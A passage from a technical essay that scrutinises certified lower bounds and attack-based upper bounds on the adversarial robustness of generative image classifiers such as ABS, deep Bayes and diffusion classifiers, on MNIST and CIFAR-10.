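Schott and colleagues reported a mean L2 bound of 0.690 ± 0.005 over the MNIST test set for ABS and 0.601 ± 0.005 for Binary ABS. The error bars come from ten runs with different random seeds. They chose the mean so they could compare their results with those of Hein and Andriushchenko, who in 2017 guaranteed a mean of 0.48 for an ordinary network. For L-infinity changes, they gave a median bound of 0.06 but did not state which model it applies to.

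It is unclear how these numbers were computed. The printed L2 formula does not follow from the equations before it, the list of hyperparameters has no value for σ, and the paper does not mention a separate search for d. Dividing the mean L2 bound of 0.690 by 28, as before, gives a weak L-infinity bound of 0.025. The published L-infinity figure of 0.06 is 2.4 times that. In the earlier example with 25 differing pixels, the corrected L-infinity formula gave 1.7 times the converted value and the printed one gave 11 times. The published ratio is closer to 1.7 than to 11, which is weak evidence that the code did not follow the printed L-infinity formula.

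The Binary ABS figure of 0.601 is harder to interpret. If it is a distance for the thresholded image, it guarantees only that an attacker must flip at least one pixel, as would any bound between 0 and 1. Flipping a pixel close to the threshold takes almost no change to the original image, so the bound would guarantee little about the original.

The original code would settle these questions. *Analysis by Synthesis* (Rauber, 2019), the notes to a complete reimplementation, says that the paper's experiments used the original version. Rauber believes the two versions are equivalent but does not guarantee it, so we can't be certain from the newer code how the published bounds were computed. The notes offer raw data for the accuracy-under-attack curves but list no lower bounds for individual images.

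### Errors in the search

A search for the nearest rival reconstruction can only return a distance that some latent vector actually attains. The reported d is therefore never smaller than the true one, and because the bound rises with d, a missed optimum makes the bound too large. If d is really 3 in the running example and the search reports 4, the reported bound is 0.667 and the correct one is 0.1. More generally, the bound changes with d at a rate of

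1/2 + σ²‖z‖² / (2(d + a)²)

which is always at least one half. Keeping the error in the bound below 0.1 therefore requires an error in d of less than 0.2.

A poor latent vector z for the image's own class usually makes the bound smaller, but the bound stays valid because the derivation holds for any z. If the search returns a = 2.5 instead of 2 with the same ‖z‖, the bound in the example falls from 0.667 to 0.442. The z with the best score need not give the largest bound. A latent vector with a = 1.5 and ‖z‖² = 12 scores slightly worse than the one in the example, but it raises the bound to 0.705 because a smaller a also shrinks the denominator. One can therefore search directly for the z that maximises the bound, though extra computing time is better spent on the rivals, where an error can make the bound invalid.

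Schott and colleagues say that they generally find a very tight estimate of the global minimum. They attribute this to the smooth, low-dimensional latent space and to sampling it by brute force before the gradient steps. These reasons are sensible, but they don't prove that the search finds the minimum, and the general problem is hard. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) shows that deciding whether a ReLU decoder can produce a given image exactly is NP-complete. Under a standard complexity assumption, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of latent dimensions. If that assumption holds, no efficient method works for every decoder, but the result doesn't rule out a thorough search of ABS, which has only eight latent dimensions and whose decoders use a smoother unit than ReLU.

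The search can also be slow in practice. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) reports that finding the latent vector for a single MNIST image takes several minutes on average and may need several restarts. The paper also proves that the problem is solvable in polynomial time when the weights are random and each layer is sufficiently wider than the one before. *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk* (2017) shows that, under similar conditions, gradient descent can make progress everywhere except near two points. But both results assume random weights, which a trained decoder doesn't have, and a target image that the generator can produce. In the search for d, the decoder usually can't produce the target image, for example when the decoder for 5s is given a 3.

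### What the ten seeds measure

The ± 0.005 in the published values measures repeatability, so it would reveal a search that misses the nearest rival in some runs, but not one that misses it in every run.

Suppose the nearest rival reconstruction lies in a small region with 1/100,000 of the prior probability, and gradient descent reaches it only from inside that region. If the 8,000 random points come from the prior, a run has about an 8% chance of placing at least one there. There is a 45% chance that all ten runs miss the region, and they can then return nearly identical values of d that are too large.

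The spread of a mean is also a poor guide to the variation on single images. If the ± 0.005 is the standard deviation of the mean between runs, and errors are independent across the 10,000 test images, it is compatible with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each image, which is most of the size of the bound. Random variation averages out over so many images, but the error from missed rivals does not, because it always has the same sign.

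A better use of ten runs is to keep the smallest d that any run finds for each image and each rival, and to compute the bound from those values. The result can't be worse than the average over the runs, and it uses 80,000 starting points instead of 8,000.

### The classifier has to search too

Even with the exact value of d, the proof would apply only to an idealised ABS that always finds the best latent vector for every class. The actual ABS has to search for these vectors again for each new image, including a perturbed one, and may not find them.

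A search that stops early gives a rival class a lower score than the exact one, so the upper bound on the rival's score still holds. The bound for the image's own class can fail, because its derivation assumes that the old latent vector z remains available after the perturbation. The classifier receives only the perturbed image and has no record of z, so its search may end at a worse latent vector.

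In the running example, a perturbation of length 0.5 is within the bound of 0.667. The exact score of the image's own class is then at least −4 − 2.5² = −10.25, and no rival class can score above −3.5² = −12.25. But if the search for the own class's score ends at a latent vector that scores below −12.25, a rival can win. An attacker could look for perturbations that make the search fail in this way without moving the image close to another digit.

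The classifier could avoid this problem with little drawback by using the same 8,000 starting points for every image and keeping the best latent vector it finds, since a later Adam step can make the score worse. It would then try the clean image's best starting point on the perturbed image too, so the own class's score could not fall below its value at that point. Computing a and ‖z‖ from that starting point, before any gradient steps, makes the lower bound on the own class's score valid for the classifier as it runs. The bound gets smaller because the starting point fits the image less well than the vector after 50 steps.

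Without gradient descent, the result would be a full certificate, apart from rounding error. Each class would be a list of 8,000 images with their penalties, and a computer could search the lists for the nearest rival. But the classifier would be different, and probably less accurate, because 8,000 points are very few for an eight-dimensional space.

### Certifying d with a grid

For ABS with its gradient steps, a certificate needs a proved lower bound on d. Sampling alone can't provide one, because the decoder might produce a closer image somewhere between the samples. But if the decoder is M-Lipschitz, moving the latent vector by ρ moves the image by at most Mρ. So if every relevant latent vector lies within ρ of some grid point, d is at least the smallest distance found on the grid minus Mρ.

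The relevant region is finite. A rival latent vector w carries a penalty of ½‖w‖², so it can't win if the penalty alone exceeds the worst total for the own class. To certify a distance ε, it is therefore enough to search where

‖w‖² ≤ ‖z‖² + (a + ε)² / σ²

In the running example with ε = 0.667, this is a ball with a radius of 4.7 around the origin.

The difficulty is the number of grid points needed. In eight dimensions, 8,000 points correspond to a grid with about three points per axis. A grid with 20 per axis has 2.56 × 10^10 points. If this grid covers a cube that just encloses the ball, its spacing is 0.47, and the centre of each cell is 0.67 from the nearest grid points. With M = 5, the decoder's image could change by up to 3.3 over that distance. If the nearest image on the grid is at distance 4, the certified d is 0.7, which is less than a, so the bound is zero.

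Reducing the loss from 3.3 to 0.5 takes about 133 points per axis, or 10^17 in total. The certified d would then be 3.5 and the bound 0.386. The ball fills only 1.6% of the cube, so most of the points are unnecessary, but more than 10^15 remain. A program needs to compute the decoder's outputs only once, because they don't depend on the test image. It can also start with a coarse grid and refine it only where the decoder's images come close to x.

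M = 5 is optimistic. Barrett and colleagues bound a network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the constants of its layers, and they train networks with each factor fixed at a chosen value. In a three-layer decoder with M = 5, for example, each layer can have a constant of 1.71. They found that network constants between about five and ten were useful. Smaller constants degraded the reconstructions too much, and larger ones left their VAEs about as fragile as ordinary ones. The ABS decoders had no such constraint, so the product of their layer constants may be much larger.

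Barrett and colleagues observed that their VAEs trained with a small constant spread the encodings of images more widely over latent space. The decoder's output changes more slowly, but the grid has more space to cover, which may cancel part of the gain. Giving the KL term more weight in training reduced the spread.

### Interval propagation

A grid with a single Lipschitz constant treats the decoder as if it were equally steep everywhere. Interval propagation instead starts with a box of latent vectors, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, and computes limits for every unit of the network in turn, up to the pixels.

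For a unit that computes 2u − v, with u and v both between 0 and 1, the upper limit uses the largest u and the smallest v, and the lower limit uses the reverse, which gives the interval from −1 to 2. For an activation function that never decreases, such as the sigmoid, the program applies the function directly to the two limits. These rules cover every layer of the ABS decoders and give a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. The distance from x to the nearest image within those limits is a proved lower bound on d for the whole box. If this bound is too small to be useful, the program splits the box and tries again.

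Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds because it does not track how units depend on each other. If two units both equal u, and u lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic uses only their separate ranges and puts the difference between −1 and 1. This looseness builds up from layer to layer, so a standard decoder may need very small boxes.

Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, used interval propagation to bound the ELBO of a VAE under L-infinity perturbations. Unlike ABS at test time, their model runs an encoder on the image, so they start with a box containing all the allowed perturbed images. The encoder maps this box to ranges for the mean and standard deviation of the latent vector, and the decoder maps those to ranges for the pixels. The largest reconstruction error and the largest KL term within these ranges give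 a lower bound on the ELBO. They train the VAE to maximise this bound instead of the ELBO itself.

The table shows the average ELBO on clean test images and the value guaranteed within the radius used in training. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| L-infinity radius | MNIST, clean | MNIST, guaranteed | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary VAE) | −28.36 | −28.36 | −76.13 | −76.13 |
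| 0.01 | −32.35 | −36.06 | −92.74 | −111.55 |
| 0.05 | −36.78 | −44.39 | −105.17 | −193.91 |
| 0.1 | −43.41 | −54.49 | −138.55 | −296.52 |

On a few MNIST digits, an attack with a radius of 0.1 lowered the ordinary VAE's ELBO from −28.28 to −113.97. The attack lowered the ELBO of the VAE trained at that radius only from −41.31 to −50.06. The training therefore reduces the damage from this attack, but it also lowers the ELBO on clean images. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.1, the guaranteed ELBO is 158 below the clean one, and the model's generated images degrade into blurs.

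### Why a class decision needs upper bounds

A guaranteed lower bound on the ELBO is not enough to protect a label. Suppose a classifier has one such VAE per class, and the ELBO for an input's own class is guaranteed to stay above −54 within some radius. The label is safe only if no other class's ELBO can rise above −54 within the same radius. Condessa and Kolter consider only attacks that lower the ELBO and leave those that raise it to future work.

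Upper bounds on the rival classes' ELBOs require the smallest possible reconstruction error and the smallest possible KL term. The paper's formulas for both can miss these minimums because they check only the two ends of each interval. If the difference between a pixel and its reconstruction lies between −1 and 2, the smallest squared error is 0, but the formula compares 1 with 4 and gives 1. The KL formula has the same problem with the mean when its interval contains 0, and with the variance when its interval contains 1. The upper bound on a rival's ELBO can then be too low, so a classifier could receive an unjustified certificate. The correction is to use 0 for any squared quantity whose interval contains 0, and to evaluate the variance term at 1 whenever its interval contains 1. The guaranteed values in the table are unaffected because they need the largest error and the largest KL term,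 which lie at the ends of the intervals.

### Training decoders that are easier to bound

*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) makes the bounds tighter by changing the training, using a method called CIVET. Like Condessa and Kolter's method, CIVET passes a box of images through the encoder to get ranges for the latent mean and standard deviation. It then finds a box in latent space that contains at least 95% of the probability under every Gaussian in those ranges. In one dimension, the hardest Gaussians to cover have the largest standard deviation and a mean at either end of the range, so a box wide enough for those is wide enough for the rest. Interval propagation through the decoder then gives an upper bound on the reconstruction error over the box. Training minimises a weighted sum of these upper bounds for boxes that hold 65%, 80% and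 95% of the probability.

On MNIST with an L-infinity radius of 0.1, CIVET's certified mean squared error per pixel was 0.0089, compared with 0.1426 for a standard VAE. The error on clean images rose from 0.0023 to 0.0027. CIVET also had a lower certified error than the Lipschitz-constrained VAEs in most comparisons. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, its error was 0.0055 and theirs was 0.0105, although they did slightly better on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. Training CIVET on CIFAR-10 took 296 minutes, compared with 45 for a standard VAE and 73 for a Lipschitz-constrained one. A version with only the 95% box took 86 minutes and still had a lower certified error than the Lipschitz-constrained VAE.

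For a classifier like ABS, it is more useful to compare the certified errors with the errors that attacks produced. For the standard MNIST VAE, the certified error was 1.6 times the largest error Xu and colleagues could cause with an attack. For CIVET, the ratio was 1.14. Interval bounds are therefore much tighter on a decoder trained with them, and a program that certifies d box by box would probably need fewer boxes. But the paper's guarantee applies to reconstruction error, not to a class label, and holds with 95% probability over the random latent vector. The boxes are also small regions around one image's encoding, whereas certifying d requires covering the whole relevant part of latent space for every rival class. It is also not known whether ten decoders trained this way would still classify digits as well as ABS.

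### Checks on an estimated bound

Without a certificate for d, a few inexpensive checks can expose a bad estimate:

- Double the number of starting points for the rival searches, keep the smallest d for each image, and recompute the bound. If the mean is still falling, the search has not converged. If it has stopped falling, a narrow region may still have escaped every run.
- Test the search on images with a known answer. Take an image that a rival's decoder produces from a known latent vector and add noise of length 1. The true d is then at most 1, and any larger result is a miss.
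- Run attacks on the same images and compare the results one by one. An attack that flips the label with a smaller change than the bound disproves the bound for that image. The reverse proves little, because the formula is loose. In the running example with a true d of 3, the smallest flipping change could be 0.69, so even a perfect attack would not expose the false bound of 0.667.
- Report the whole distribution, including the share of images with a bound of zero. A mean of 0.69 could come from a test set where every image has that bound, or from one where half have zero and the rest 1.38. A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, asked for something similar in a paper on lower bounds for ordinary networks: a histogram of the ratio between the attack's perturbation and the lower bound for each image. Any ratio below 1 marks an image for which the bound is wrong.

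## Finding an upper bound with attacks

A classifier with a mean lower bound of 0.690 could have minimal perturbations of about 0.7 or about 7, because the bound's formula assumes the least favourable geometry for every image. A small lower bound could therefore mean that the classifier is fragile or only that the bound is loose. Attacks help distinguish these cases by giving an upper bound on the minimal perturbation.

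Most attacks follow a gradient. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker computes how the gap between two class scores changes with each pixel, takes a small step that shrinks the gap, moves the image back if it has gone beyond the permitted distance, and repeats. On an ordinary network, each gradient takes about as much computation as a few classifications.

Generative classifiers rarely have such a convenient gradient. ABS computes its scores by searching latent space, and standard software has no built-in derivative for that search. The classifiers of Li and colleagues draw random latent vectors, so the gradient differs each time it is computed. Other classifiers compute a likelihood by simulating a long process, and computing a single gradient can take more than an hour.

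If the gradient is missing or misleading, PGD may fail even when a tiny change to the input would fool the classifier. This is gradient masking, the effect behind Goodfellow's counterexample to CLEVER. The attack then finds a large perturbation or none at all, so the upper bound is valid but far too high. If the lower-bound calculation misses the nearest rival reconstruction, that bound is too high as well. Both errors make the classifier look more robust than it is, so comparing the two estimates may not reveal either error.

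### A gradient for ABS

Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of ABS prevents the computation of gradients, and that this might give it an unfair advantage. But for an idealised ABS that always finds the best latent vector, the gradient has a simple formula. At the best latent vector z, a small shift in z leaves the score unchanged to first order. When the image moves slightly, we can therefore ignore the resulting shift in z and differentiate only the reconstruction error. The gradient of the score of class k is

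(G_k(z) − x) / σ²

Subtracting the gradients of two classes cancels x. If w is the rival's best latent vector, the gap between the own class c and the rival j shrinks fastest when the image moves in the direction

G_j(w) − G_c(z)

that is, from the own class's reconstruction towards the rival's. An attacker needs only the latent searches that ABS runs anyway. The formula breaks down where two latent vectors tie for best, and it is approximate for the real ABS, whose search may stop short of the optimum.

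### The attacks on ABS

Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each model and kept, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any of them found. The attacks belong to a few families:

- Transfer attacks compute a perturbation on a substitute network that does have gradients. They then look for the smallest multiple of it that fools the target.
- Decision-based attacks use only the label. The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The Pointwise Attack, which Schott and colleagues introduced to change as few pixels as possible, adds black and white specks until the label flips. It then resets changed pixels one by one for as long as the label stays wrong.
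- Estimated-gradient attacks nudge each pixel in turn and record how the scores change. An MNIST gradient then takes at least 785 classifications, each with ten latent searches. The researchers repeated these attacks with several nudge sizes.
- Latent Descent, which they designed for ABS, finds the most likely wrong digit and moves the image 1% of the way towards that digit's reconstruction. It repeats this until the label flips and then searches along the line back to the original image for the smallest change that works.

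Latent Descent moves in the direction G_j(w) − x, which is not the direction in which the gap shrinks fastest. This direction is chosen only to bring the image closer to the rival, not to worsen the fit of the image's own class. In the running example, with a = 2, d = 4 and a right angle at the image, Latent Descent reaches the boundary after 1.5, while the exact distance is 1.34. For these values of a and d, its path is at most 15% too long at any angle, provided the prior penalties are equal and the two reconstructions stay fixed. On a real decoder the reconstructions move with the image, and the excess could be larger.

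### Results on MNIST

The table gives the median size of the smallest perturbation found, followed by the remaining accuracy at a fixed perturbation size (1.5 in L2, 0.3 in L-infinity and 12 pixels in L0). An image that a model misclassifies without any attack counts as zero, and a failed attack counts as infinity.

| Model | L2 | L-infinity | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
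| Madry et al., adversarially trained | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| ABS | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary ABS | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

Fooling ABS took an L2 perturbation about twice as large as fooling the standard network did. The network that Madry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples was only slightly more robust in L2 than the standard one, which is consistent with its training on L-infinity perturbations.

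Accuracy at one fixed perturbation size can mislead. ABS looks much weaker in L-infinity at the threshold of 0.3, but Madry and colleagues optimised their network for that size. According to Schott and colleagues, Binary ABS would have been well ahead of that network at 0.35. This is partly due to the thresholding of pixels, since a standard network with the same thresholding reached a median perturbation size of 0.34.

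A change of 0.44 can't push a fully black or fully white pixel across Binary ABS's threshold. For about half the images, the attacks must therefore have changed the label by flipping only grey pixels.

Comparing norms gives another check without running more attacks. The median L2 perturbation for Binary ABS was 1.3, which is enough to flip only about seven pure black or white pixels, while the median L0 perturbation was 36 pixels. Either the L2 attacks flipped dozens of grey pixels, or the L0 figure is too high, because an L2 perturbation that changes fewer pixels is also a better L0 perturbation. An evaluator should therefore measure every successful perturbation in all the norms, not only the one its attack minimised.

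### No single attack was best

The best attack differed from model to model. These are the median L2 distances for the most informative attacks. The DeepFool attack moves the input to where a linear approximation places the decision boundary.

| Attack | Standard | Madry et al. | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 1.1 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Boundary | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Pointwise | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
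| PGD, true gradients | 1.1 | 4.8 | – | – |
| PGD, estimated gradients | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| DeepFool, estimated gradients | 1.3 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Latent Descent | – | – | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Smallest per image | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Testing the Madry network only with PGD and true gradients would have given 4.8 instead of 1.4. Madry and colleagues had reported a median above 5. The table contains a warning sign of this kind of error. An attack should do at least as well with the true gradient as with an estimate of it, but here the estimate gave the smaller perturbation, 3.4. This suggests that the network's true gradients are a poor guide to its decision boundary.

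The attack built for ABS was not the strongest on either version of it. On Binary ABS, its median perturbation was 2.6, twice the median for all attacks combined. The Boundary Attack, which had done so well against the Madry network, did even worse, with a median of 6.0. It makes sense to design an attack around a classifier's structure and to run generic attacks too.

### The gap between 2.3 and 0.690

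For ABS, the attacks gave 2.3 and the estimated lower bound was 0.690. The ratio of 3.3 is not quite meaningful, because 2.3 is a median and 0.690 a mean. Schott and colleagues did not publish the matching figures, but the published ones limit how much this can matter. Half the images needed at least 2.3, and another 30% needed more than 1.5. Even if the remaining 20% needed nothing at all, the mean attack distance would be at least

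0.5 × 2.3 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.6

which is 2.3 times the mean lower bound. So most of the gap is real and not a product of mixing the two averages.

A loose lower bound could account for the entire gap between it and the distance an attack finds. In the running example, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.667. If the decoder for the image's own class can follow the perturbed image and the prior penalties are equal, the true distance is at least 2, three times as much.

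Weak attacks could also account for some of it. The combined median of 2.3 is lower than that of any single attack, so different attacks were best on different images, and adding another good one would probably lower the median further. Schott and colleagues also didn't design any attack to make the latent search fail. Such an attack would exploit the difference between the version of ABS that the proof covers and the one that actually runs.

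"Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST" argues that the perturbed images are evidence of robustness, because many look as if they lie between two digits. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Latent Descent blends the image with a reconstruction of another digit. Its results would look this way even if a much smaller, meaningless change could also fool the classifier.

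### A stronger attack on ABS

*On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) describes an attack that differentiates through the latent search. Each gradient step of the search depends on the image, so in principle the chain rule gives the effect of every pixel on the final latent vector. Over a long search, this takes a lot of computation and the gradient tends to vanish. The attack therefore lets the search finish, reruns the last five steps, and differentiates only through those. It runs from two starting points, the clean image and an image that the generator can produce exactly, and keeps the smaller perturbation.

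They tested it on versions of ABS that they had trained themselves, only to tell 3s from 5s. The average L2 distances below are half the published ones because their pixel values run from −1 to 1, rather than on the 0–1 scale used here.

| Latent dimensions | Latent Descent | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.08 | 2.43 |
| 16 | 2.83 | 2.07 |
| 32 | 2.67 | 1.95 |

With eight latent dimensions, as in the original ABS, the new attack found perturbations 21% smaller. We can't compare the 2.43 directly with the 2.3 of Schott and colleagues, because the networks, the images and the number of rival classes all differ. But the same 21% reduction in Latent Descent's median of 2.7 on the original model would give 2.1, which is only slightly below the combined 2.3 and still three times the lower bound. By this rough estimate, the gap is due more to the loose bound than to weak attacks.

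The gradient formula for ABS may also explain why the improvement was modest. Once the search has converged, a pixel's effect on the latent vector no longer changes the score to first order, so differentiating through the search should add little. The improvement may instead come from attacking both classes at once or from the extra starting point. DefenseGAN is a defence that reconstructs the image with a generative model and passes the reconstruction to an ordinary network, so the latent vector does affect the result directly. With eight latent dimensions, the same attack halved the average distance on DefenseGAN, from 5.80 to 2.88 on the 0–1 scale.

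Chen, Xie and Zhu also found that ABS becomes less robust as its latent space grows. They looked at the best reconstruction of each adversarial image under both decoders. A decoder trained on one digit could not reproduce the other digit well with eight latent dimensions, but it could with 32. They call the latent vectors that allow this "holes". A rival decoder with such holes can produce an image close to x, which reduces d and therefore the distance that the lower bound guarantees. Restricting the search to latent vectors typical of the training data brought no significant gain. Even so, they judged the robustness of ABS comparable to that of adversarial training.

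An Ju discusses the same weakness in the thesis *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, and attributes what Ju calls out-of-domain reconstructions to overpowered generators. Ju reports that a remedy for these reconstructions, together with other extensions, extended robust generative classifiers from simple digits to structured colour images. Ju and David Wagner also developed E-ABS, which extends ABS to more complex images.

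### Deep Bayes

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences, including the deep Bayes classifiers of Li and colleagues, and reduced the accuracy of all of them well below the published figures. Nearly all thirteen had already been tested against attacks designed specifically for them.

For deep Bayes they chose the variant that Li and colleagues had found most robust. For each class, an encoder turns the image into a distribution over latent vectors, and the classifier draws ten samples from it. One decoder then reconstructs the image from each sample, and another predicts the label. The class score combines the two decoders' errors with two terms for how probable the latent vector is.

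The original evaluation already contained evidence that its attacks were too weak. On MNIST, attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.5 failed to reduce accuracy to zero, even though that limit lets an attacker turn every pixel the same mid-grey, which leaves no digit to recognise. When an attack fails at a size where success must be possible, the problem is with the attack. Anyone can run this test with little effort.

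Tramèr and colleagues first tried a few standard tests, such as running PGD for more steps and drawing more latent samples, but these had little effect. They then tried random perturbations, and a few thousand attempts cut the MNIST accuracy below 50%. This worked because the classifier's random sampling made it mislabel even unaltered test images 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until it was misclassified. For an image with a 5% chance of error, 14 attempts give a better-than-even chance of success.

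To build a more reliable attack, they compared the terms of the score and found that only the label error differed much between classes. They therefore ran standard PGD on that term alone, averaging over 100 latent samples instead of 10 to steady the gradient. Accuracy fell below 5% on MNIST with perturbations of L-infinity size 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of size 8/255. A detector that Li and colleagues had added to reject suspicious inputs caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

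The CIFAR-10 version had an even simpler weakness. It models features that an ordinary image network extracts from the pixels, not the pixels themselves. The researchers altered an image until its features matched those of an image from another class, and this fooled the classifier and the detector every time.

It is unclear how much of this applies to ABS, and Tramèr and colleagues leave the question as an exercise for the reader. ABS runs no encoder at test time, has no network that predicts the label and does not depend on another network's features, so the attacks that worked best here have no obvious counterpart for ABS. The failure is weaker evidence against comparing likelihoods than against the score used here, in which the image likelihood hardly affected the choice of class.

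The random errors also complicate the definition of a minimal perturbation. If a classifier sometimes mislabels the clean image, a perturbation of size zero sometimes "flips" the decision. One remedy is to fix the random numbers, which makes the classifier deterministic. When Tramèr and colleagues did this on MNIST, accuracy on clean images did not change, and their attack's success rate rose from 90% to 100%. The other remedy is to count a perturbation only if it flips the label with at least a stated probability. An upper and a lower bound are comparable only if they use the same convention.

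### A likelihood classifier with no robustness at all

Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, built a CIFAR-10 classifier that computes likelihoods by gradually turning an image into noise. A neural network guides the process, and integrating along the path gives the log-likelihood. The calculation runs once for each class, with the label as an extra input to the network. The classifier labelled 95.04% of clean images correctly, close to the 95.42% of a comparable discriminative network and better than earlier generative classifiers.

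Attacking the classifier was slow. One forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, so forty steps of PGD would take two and a half days. The researchers therefore tested only 216 images. They also checked their gradients against numerical estimates. PGD fooled the classifier on every image, with perturbations of L-infinity size 8/255 and with perturbations of L2 size 0.5.

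The small sample hardly weakens this result. If the true robust accuracy were above 1.4%, a random sample of 216 images would contain at least one image that withstood the attack more than 95% of the time. Masked gradients are not a concern either, because each successful attack proves that an adversarial perturbation exists. However, the result gives only an upper bound of 0.5 on the minimal L2 perturbation of every tested image, and for many of them the true value could be far smaller.

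This also shows what an expensive gradient can hide. Had the researchers settled for a few cheap attacks that needed no gradients, they might well have reported a robust classifier. (Why the robustness seen on MNIST did not carry over to photographs is a separate question.)

### Diffusion classifiers

A diffusion classifier adds noise to the image at many levels and has a network predict that noise once for each class. It then picks the class with the smallest weighted error. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested such a classifier on CIFAR-10, along with an extended version called the Robust Diffusion Classifier. Before classifying an input, the extended version alters it by up to 8/255 per pixel, in five steps, to raise its likelihood under the model as a whole. The table shows the paper's results for 512 test images. The attacks were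 run with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong methods.

| Classifier | Clean | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Network trained against L-infinity attacks | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |
| Network trained against L2 attacks | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% |

The main result is 75.67%, 4.77 points above the best adversarially trained network. With 512 images, sampling error alone is nearly four points either way. Under L2 attacks, the network trained against them still did better.

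Most of the L-infinity robustness comes from the alteration step, which is also the hardest part to attack. Its exact gradient requires second derivatives and a lot of memory. For the main result, the researchers approximated this gradient by running the step normally but computing the gradient as if the step changed nothing. They could compare the approximation with exact gradients only for a version with one alteration step instead of five, where accuracy was 69.92% under the approximate attack and 69.53% under the exact attack, a difference of two images.

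That is reassuring for one step. But going from one step to five raised the measured accuracy by almost six points, and the approximation becomes cruder with every step it leaves out. The increase could come from real robustness or from a weaker attack, and we can't tell which from the comparison at one step.

Chen and colleagues offer other evidence against gradient masking. Repeated gradients of their classifier pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.98. An attack that also tried to keep the likelihood high, so that the alteration step would not change the image, did no better than the main one. However, they report that computing each alteration step from a single random noise level "greatly improves the robustness", and attribute this to the added randomness. A gain from randomness needs to be tested with more attacks.

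They also calculated that an ideal diffusion model would achieve 100% robust accuracy. This model has the smallest possible error on the training and test images together, so it has in effect memorised the test images and can easily recognise slightly altered copies of them. The result is therefore weak evidence of robustness on new images.

The recent record of a related defence, diffusion purification, gives reason for caution because it shows how far a published robust accuracy can drop when the attack improves. Diffusion purification uses a diffusion model to clean the image before an ordinary network classifies it. Chen and colleagues cut the robust accuracy of one such system, DiffPure, from 71.29% to 44.53% by using exact gradients and larger steps. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an experimental evaluation which found that earlier work had overestimated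 the robustness gains from diffusion models. These results don't transfer to a diffusion classifier, which has no separate network at the end for an attacker to exploit and whose gradients are far less random than DiffPure's.

Independent tests of such designs are also harder to find. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that rely on randomness or optimisation loops at test time. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), it does so because adaptive attacks often break these defences and testing them takes more care and resources. The exclusion covers ABS, deep Bayes and the Robust Diffusion Classifier. Anyone who quotes an upper bound for one of them should therefore state which attacks produced it, how many steps and random samples they used, and whether the gradients were exact.

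For the plain diffusion classifier, AutoAttack could use the gradients directly, so its figures are easier to trust. AutoAttack failed on 76.95% of the images at an L2 size of 0.5, so the mean attack distance must be at least 0.38. Chen and colleagues later proved an average certified radius of only 0.156 for this type of classifier.

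## Bounds for classifiers built from diffusion models

The 0.156 figure is calculated the same way as the ABS bound, by dividing the gap between class scores by the fastest rate at which it can shrink. That rate was easy to find for ABS because no network processes the image at test time. A diffusion classifier passes the image through a large network hundreds of times, but it adds random noise to the image first, and that noise alone limits how fast the scores can change. Bounding the network layer by layer would give a rate too high to be useful.

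### Class scores from denoising errors

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Training adds Gaussian noise of level σ_t to every pixel of a real image x, and a network learns to recover x from the noisy image. The many noise levels used range from barely visible to strong enough to erase the image. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly at decreasing noise levels. If the network also receives a class label y, it acts as a separate denoiser for each class, written here as h_t(·, y).

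The noisy versions of the image play the part of latent variables, so a diffusion model has an ELBO too:

log p(x|y) ≥ C − Σ_t w_t E‖h_t(x + σ_t u, y) − x‖²

Here u is standard Gaussian noise, E averages over it, w_t is the weight of noise level t, and C is the same for every class. The better the denoiser for class y recovers the image, the higher the ELBO. A diffusion classifier leaves out C and takes an average:

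f_y(x) = −(1/(DT)) Σ_t w_t E‖h_t(x + σ_t u, y) − x‖²

D is the number of pixel values (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image), and T is the number of noise levels. When all weights equal 1, the score is the negative of the mean squared error per pixel value.

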